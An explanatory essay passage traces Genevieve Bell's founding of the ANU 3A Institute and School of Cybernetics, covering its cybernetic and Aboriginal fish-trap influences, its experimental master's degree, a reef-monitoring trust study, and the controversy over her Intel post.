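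In 1971 the computer scientist Alan Kay told a meeting at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory that the best way to predict the future was to invent it. Bell found remarkable hubris in the remark, but also something productive, and she kept some of that outlook. When people asked whether she was optimistic about the future, she answered, "I'm just going to build a better one." But she objected to people who try to invent the future without knowing any history.

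Cybernetics was one of the pasts Bell chose. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field after the Greek word for a helmsman and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. When a boat drifts, the helmsman turns the rudder and watches how the boat responds before turning it again. In any system with this kind of feedback, the output becomes part of the next input.

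Cyberneticians also spoke of circular causality, meaning that the parts of a system act on one another. Suppose a smart lift favours the busiest floors. People on the quiet floors wait longer, so some take the stairs, and the software then records even less demand there. An engineer who studied only the software would miss why recorded demand fell, because people's choices are part of the loop.

Wiener and others developed these ideas at the Macy conferences, ten meetings held between 1946 and 1953. Mathematicians, psychologists, anthropologists and others discussed computers alongside child development and the consciousness of octopuses. In 2020 Bell wrote that the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson created and curated the meetings with Wiener. In *Touching the future* she said that Mead and Bateson curated them "in part", which is more accurate because the neurophysiologist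 Warren McCulloch chaired the meetings. The story probably appealed to her because it included anthropologists near the start of modern computing.

AI got its name at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers proposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Bell thought much was lost in the change from cybernetics to AI, including feedback, critical inquiry and the idea of a system made up of technology, people and ecology. On Intel's podcast in 2022 she called AI cybernetics with the people and the environment stripped out, though she added that this wasn't a serious argument. She was right to qualify the remark, since she writes in her own essay that the Dartmouth group was interdisciplinary by the standards of the 1950s and that some of its organisers had taken part in the earlier conversations about cybernetics.

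Bell knew about cybernetics while at Intel, since she and Dourish mentioned it in their 2011 book. But the ANU's founding announcement doesn't mention it, and she never says Intel led her to it. In 2021 she thanked a colleague, Jochen Trumpf, for answering an early question on the subject and listening to her talk about it ever since. She probably adopted it as a framework only after she moved to the ANU. Cybernetics gave her belief in putting people first an older and more academic pedigree than a career in the computer industry could.

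Bell's other reference point was the Brewarrina fish traps, known locally as Ngunnhu, on the Barwon River in New South Wales. She first saw them in an old photograph in the Guardian and visited in December 2018. Generations of Aboriginal people had arranged stones in long curves, with enclosures that caught fish at different river levels and pens that kept them alive in cool running water. The builders had to understand the river and its fish. The catch fed large gatherings of different Aboriginal nations.

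In 2020 Bell said that she had taken three principles from the traps. The traps were safe for people and the environment, sustainable because the builders worked with the river, and responsible because people took only as many fish as they needed. The institute's later mission includes all three principles as "safely", "sustainably" and "responsibly". Bell may have made the connection some time after the visit, since her statement of the mission eleven months after it included only "safely" of the three.

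Bell told Seriously Social that people built the fish traps 40,000 years ago, but in her essay she gave estimates of 4,000, 10,000 and 40,000 years and said the debate was continuing. Her argument holds even at the lowest figure, which is about twenty times the age of the railways. Nothing connects this model to Intel. It fits better with her childhood at her mother's field sites, where she lived in Aboriginal communities, and with her wish to begin from the country she had returned to. The traps are an incomplete model for AI, however, because the people who ate the fish also maintained the traps and could see how they worked, whereas most people who ride in a smart lift will never see its software.

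## How did the institute work, and which methods came from Intel?

The institute had planned to spend about three years on case studies before teaching anyone, but instead put most of its early effort into a master's degree. According to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), Bell expected the world to have changed too much by then, and wanted people trained in safer ways of designing AI to be working in organisations straight away.

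### Teaching a field while inventing it

Bell described how the degree began in her speech to its first graduates (3A Institute, *Graduation of the #3Aifirstcohort and Director, Genevieve Bell's commencement address*, 2020). On 8 June 2018, she and her colleagues Elizabeth Williams and Ehsan Nabavi were planning a one-week masterclass. They drew boxes on her office window to show how students would move from solving problems to asking questions, and then to framing them. A few days later, the dean told Bell that she seemed to have enough for a master's programme. New degrees at the ANU usually took years to approve, but applications for this one opened on 3 September.

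The institute had money for ten students but received 174 applications, about half of them in the last few hours. Bell got a loan from the vice-chancellor for five more places, then added a sixteenth without telling him. KPMG, Macquarie Group and Microsoft, which had joined Data61 as partners (iTnews, *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*), helped pay for the scholarships and suggested ideas for the students to explore.

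The 16 students, who came from a range of disciplines and professions, started in February 2019. The institute had looked for people who could cope with uncertainty and work with others very unlike themselves. The students studied the history of technologies, analysed systems that companies were already using, and learned enough programming and electronics to build their own cyber-physical systems. Each did a final project with an industry or research partner in early 2020. Staff revised the courses while teaching them, using the students' video diaries, surveys and review workshops.

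In *The New Cybernetics*, Broudo records Bell's example of what framing a question means. Suppose somebody is developing an app to help people buy a sweater that matches their trousers. An engineer might ask how to improve the matching. Bell wanted students to ask first what the app was for and what it took for granted, including fast fashion, credit cards, just-in-time supply chains and a trail of personal data. They could then ask whether they wanted more of that world.

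The lecturer who had found nothing new in Bell's three questions raised another objection in Higher Education Whisperer's *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019), written at the institute's opening. The lecturer wrote that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and succeed even more rarely. The post cites the Bauhaus, the German art and design school, which suffered from internal conflict and outside pressure. It also cites Griffith University, where the first head of environmental studies had to work out what the field was in the early 1970s, though Griffith still teaches it. Two cases can't show how often such attempts fail, and the Griffith one is encouraging. Students still took a risk, because they gave up a year for a qualification that no employer had heard of.

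The institute said its students were there to help work out the subject. It told applicants they were joining an experiment, and in its publication *2021* (2020) it promised to stabilise the programme in 2022, after three experimental rounds. By mid-2020 it still had no name for the kind of engineer it was training.

Half of the first cohort wanted to go on to a PhD. Five of them began one at the institute in July 2020, according to the 3A Institute's *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice* (2020), and their task was to set an agenda for the new field. Other graduates have taken senior jobs in digital services, data and AI in governments, non-profits and industry, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, the application pack for 2027, which doesn't give a number. The institute had picked 16 people out of 174, partly for what they had already achieved,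 so their later careers are weak evidence of what the degree added.

Grades don't help either, because a mark that nearly everyone gets can't show who learned the most. The student newspaper Woroni, repeating figures that a whistleblower gave the Australian Financial Review, reported that high distinctions, the top grade, went to all 16 members of the first cohort and to 91% of the work graded between 2019 and 2024. The ANU replied that small cohorts often have higher grades, which may be true.

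### Divers and machines on the reef

Late in 2018 the institute approached the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), which monitors the health of the Great Barrier Reef. The marine park is about the size of Italy, and people collected and processed most of the data by hand. AIMS planned to use many more autonomous vehicles, above and below the water. According to the 3A Institute's *Cyber Physical Systems in Practice* (2020), AIMS's target was to produce twice as much information a year, in half the time and at half the unit cost. The 3A Institute wanted to see how an organisation designs, builds and manages such systems while it is still adopting them.

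Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of a roadmap for Australian robotics, describe the study. The researchers interviewed AIMS scientists and technicians and combined the interviews with three other methods:

- Origin stories trace how a system came to exist, including who proposed it and what problem they wanted it to solve. A vehicle that managers bought to save money may face different expectations from one they bought to keep divers out of danger.
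- Organisational discourse analysis examines the language people use at work for what they take for granted. It matters, for instance, whether staff talk about an underwater glider as a tool or as a replacement for somebody.
- Critical systems heuristics is a set of questions that the Swiss scholar Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s. It asks who benefits from a system, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and who has to live with the results without having a say. Researchers ask each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be, and the gap between the answers shows where people might dispute the design.

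The main finding was that people at AIMS trusted data from human divers more than automated data. They said the divers had direct experience of the reef and could use it, along with common sense, to notice mistakes. The researchers also concluded that some of the trust came simply from the divers being human.

This matters for assurance because scientists who need a monitoring system's data may not trust it, even if the system works perfectly. If they sent divers to recheck every glider reading, much of the planned saving would disappear.

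But the study measured trust, which can be misplaced. Divers get tired and disagree with one another, while a badly calibrated sensor can repeat the same error thousands of times. To find out which data deserved more confidence, researchers would have to send divers and vehicles over the same stretches of reef and compare the results. Devitt and colleagues also don't report the number of interviewees, or how much of the extra trust came from the divers' skill and how much from their being human. All the interviewees worked at one organisation, where automated collection was still limited, so their views might change as they got used to the machines. The chapter describes the work as ongoing.

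*Begin with the human*, a 2020 book chapter by Williams, Nabavi, Bell and six others, takes a more theoretical approach to trust. It discusses how hard it is to model control systems that might learn, evolve and act without human intervention. It then presents a framework for thinking about trust and safety when people and machines work as a team, and demonstrates it on a historical example. The title would suit one of Bell's Intel talks, but her Intel team worked differently, by going out and watching people. A historical example can show that the framework helps explain events, but not that engineers who use it build safer machines.

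### The methods with an Intel precedent

Fieldwork is the method that most clearly came from Intel. The ANU's research profile of the School of Cybernetics, which grew out of the institute, lists design ethnography among the fields the school draws on. Salvador and Mateas were teaching a method of that name at Intel in 1997. The reef study also resembles Anderson's advice that an ethnographer in a company should study the company itself, although the study's researchers came from outside. They arrived later than Salvador and Mateas recommended, after AIMS had already decided it wanted autonomous vehicles. Bell and her colleagues described nothing like discourse analysis or critical systems heuristics in their work at Intel.

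Bell didn't bring all of her Intel methods to the institute. She told Broudo that she had grown up with research that sorts people into segments by psychology or behaviour, and that she often wondered what this desire for tidy boxes missed.

Bell herself linked mixed teams to Intel. In an interview with Gibb for the Brunswick Group's magazine, she said one of the joys of being an anthropologist among engineers was working in teams that "never looked or sounded like me". She had learned to lead people with whom she shared no shorthand. The institute's staff included a nuclear physicist, a medical anthropologist, a journalist, computer scientists and systems engineers. Bell applied the same principle to the students, a group with no equivalent at Intel.

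Prototyping changed more in the move from Intel to the institute. Bell's Intel team built trial devices based on its fieldwork. At the institute, Bell called the master's degree a prototype, and staff tested some of its material as short courses in large Australian companies. The institute said it had taken this approach from "the innovator's handbook", a set of practices shared across the technology industry. When the dean suggested a degree, Bell also thought of a university precedent, the curriculum that the Stanford computer scientist George Forsythe had stapled together in 1968, when computer science was also a new field.

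Alexandra Zafiroglu, one of Bell's Intel colleagues, followed her to Canberra. Zafiroglu earned a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Brown University in 2004 and spent 15 years at Intel, according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *Alex Zafiroglu*. She worked in advanced research, in the Digital Home division and on the Internet of Things, specialised in home life, and is a co-inventor on 11 patents. Intel made her a principal engineer in 2016. She had joined the institute as a professor by November 2019, too late to have designed the first master's course or started the reef study. She later led research on a series of performances in which people danced with drones. Bell told Gibb that this work was about rapport and empathy between people and computational objects, which is close to what Bell had argued at Intel in 2013 about relationships with devices.

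### Regulating and resisting

When Intel's social scientists told the company that a product was wrong for a family, it usually designed a better one. The institute taught its students to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. The ANU School of Cybernetics lists "Just because we can make a system autonomous, should we?" among the institute's questions about autonomy. When considering agency, students ask who has access to the override. When considering intent, they ask whom the system serves and what power the people who commission it have over the people it affects.

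Regulation became a separate subject. For any system, students had to ask which laws applied and whether they were adequate, since a machine designed in one country may operate in another with different data. By late 2019 the institute had also started to consider professional standards for its graduates.

In 2021 Bell described her recent work as equipping people to "design, manage, regulate, and resist, where necessary, AI-powered systems", a brief that a chipmaker seems unlikely to give its researchers. She made the remark in a lecture's acknowledgements and didn't say when resistance is necessary or what form it should take. It could mean an engineer refusing to build a system, a regulator banning it or a resident switching it off, and each would need different legal protection.

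The School still works on regulation. Its 2026 publications include a conference paper by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy for managing severe risks from its models. They examine the policy's affordances, meaning what it encourages, allows or discourages people to do.

### Three habits from the Garran Oration

That lecture was the 2021 Garran Oration, which Bell gave to a conference of public servants in November. In it she described three habits of organisations that build good systems.

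Bell called the first habit "iterative communications". The early cyberneticians returned to the same conversations over days, weeks and years, so their ideas had time to change. Bell thought organisations should expect to do the same, because their first answer may not be the right one.

Productive discomfort comes from putting people with different training and experience in the same room. They struggle to find a common vocabulary, and Bell wanted leaders to treat the resulting disagreement as a source of ideas. The institute had seen this among its own students, whose differences sometimes led to what it called "the most painful arguments".

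Bell used "strength and grace" to mean that an idea should be firm enough to keep its shape when other people take it up, yet loose enough for them to change it. She thought cybernetics had lasted because it offered a framework without prescribing what to do.

Bell presented these habits as lessons from the 1940s, but she had learned at least some of them elsewhere. She had already told the graduating students in July 2020 that she learned from setting up their degree that ideas need grace. Her remarks to Gibb suggest that she got used to productive discomfort at Intel. The history is also weak evidence for general advice, because Bell chose one group that was already famous and didn't compare it with successful organisations that lacked these habits. She acknowledged that, on one reading, cybernetics had failed to shape the world as intended.

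Grace is also awkward in a safety rule, because a lift inspector needs to know exactly which lifts pass, whereas a school can let its graduates reinterpret an idea.

### The Intel post after 2017

Bell kept her Intel post while she ran the institute, and Intel paid her until 15 November 2024, more than ten months after she became the ANU's vice-chancellor. The post was public, since a 2022 author note for Bell and Euchner lists both jobs in the same sentence. It became controversial only in December 2024, when the Australian Financial Review reported that Intel had still been paying her while she was vice-chancellor.

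The staff union was already unhappy with Bell's management. *Union calls on ANU Vice-Chancellor to go after second job revealed* (Bushnell, 2024) reports that the union cited the second job among its reasons for calling on her to resign. A university spokesperson replied that Bell had disclosed the job in the normal way and that academics commonly work with outside organisations.

The chancellor, Julie Bishop, and the pro-chancellor gave a fuller defence in January in *Statement from Chancellor and Pro-Chancellor on Vice-Chancellor Bell’s former role with Intel* (Bishop and Kitchen, 2025). They wrote that Bell had disclosed the post since 2017 and that the university had approved it under all its relevant policies, including its 52-day rule on paid outside work. They called the role and the pay limited, but didn't say what Bell did for Intel or how much she earned. They were also defending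 their own council's decision, since it had endorsed the disclosures and appointed her.

No evidence shows that Bell's post at Intel affected the institute's work. Intel did not sponsor the first master's cohort, and neither the degree nor the reef study was about its products. The companies that did sponsor the cohort had a more visible influence, through the topics they suggested. But disclosure of the post shows only that the university knew about a possible conflict of interest. The conflict was real, because Bell was training people to regulate AI while taking money from a company that sells chips to run it. Without an account of her duties at Intel, outsiders can't rule out subtler effects, such as people avoiding certain topics because of her post.

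### From institute to school

In January 2021 the ANU turned the institute into the School of Cybernetics, its first new school in more than 30 years, with Bell as director. The master's programme moved there too. The school officially launched on 29 November 2022, according to OpenGov Asia. Bell stopped being director when she became vice-chancellor at the start of 2024.

Bell resigned as vice-chancellor in September 2025. Brookes, in *Genevieve Bell relents*, quotes her plan to take study leave and then return to the School as a distinguished professor, but the news agency AAP reported in 2026 that she had left the university. Zafiroglu's position at the School is now honorary.

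The ANU School of Cybernetics has continued without them, though with less money. Staff at its college told Woroni that its budget, like those of many faculties, had been cut substantially. The college is not going through a formal restructure but still has to meet its financial goals, according to ANU's *Change Proposals and Consultation*. Applications for the 2027 master's programme closed in August 2026, and the School will admit at most 20 students. Australians will pay A$39,925 for the year unless they win a scholarship.

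The courses still use the institute's guiding questions, and students will also do 140 hours of professional experience. But the School no longer describes the degree as training for a new branch of engineering. In the application pack, it answers the question of whether this is a science or an engineering degree by calling it "a degree in the field of cybernetics".
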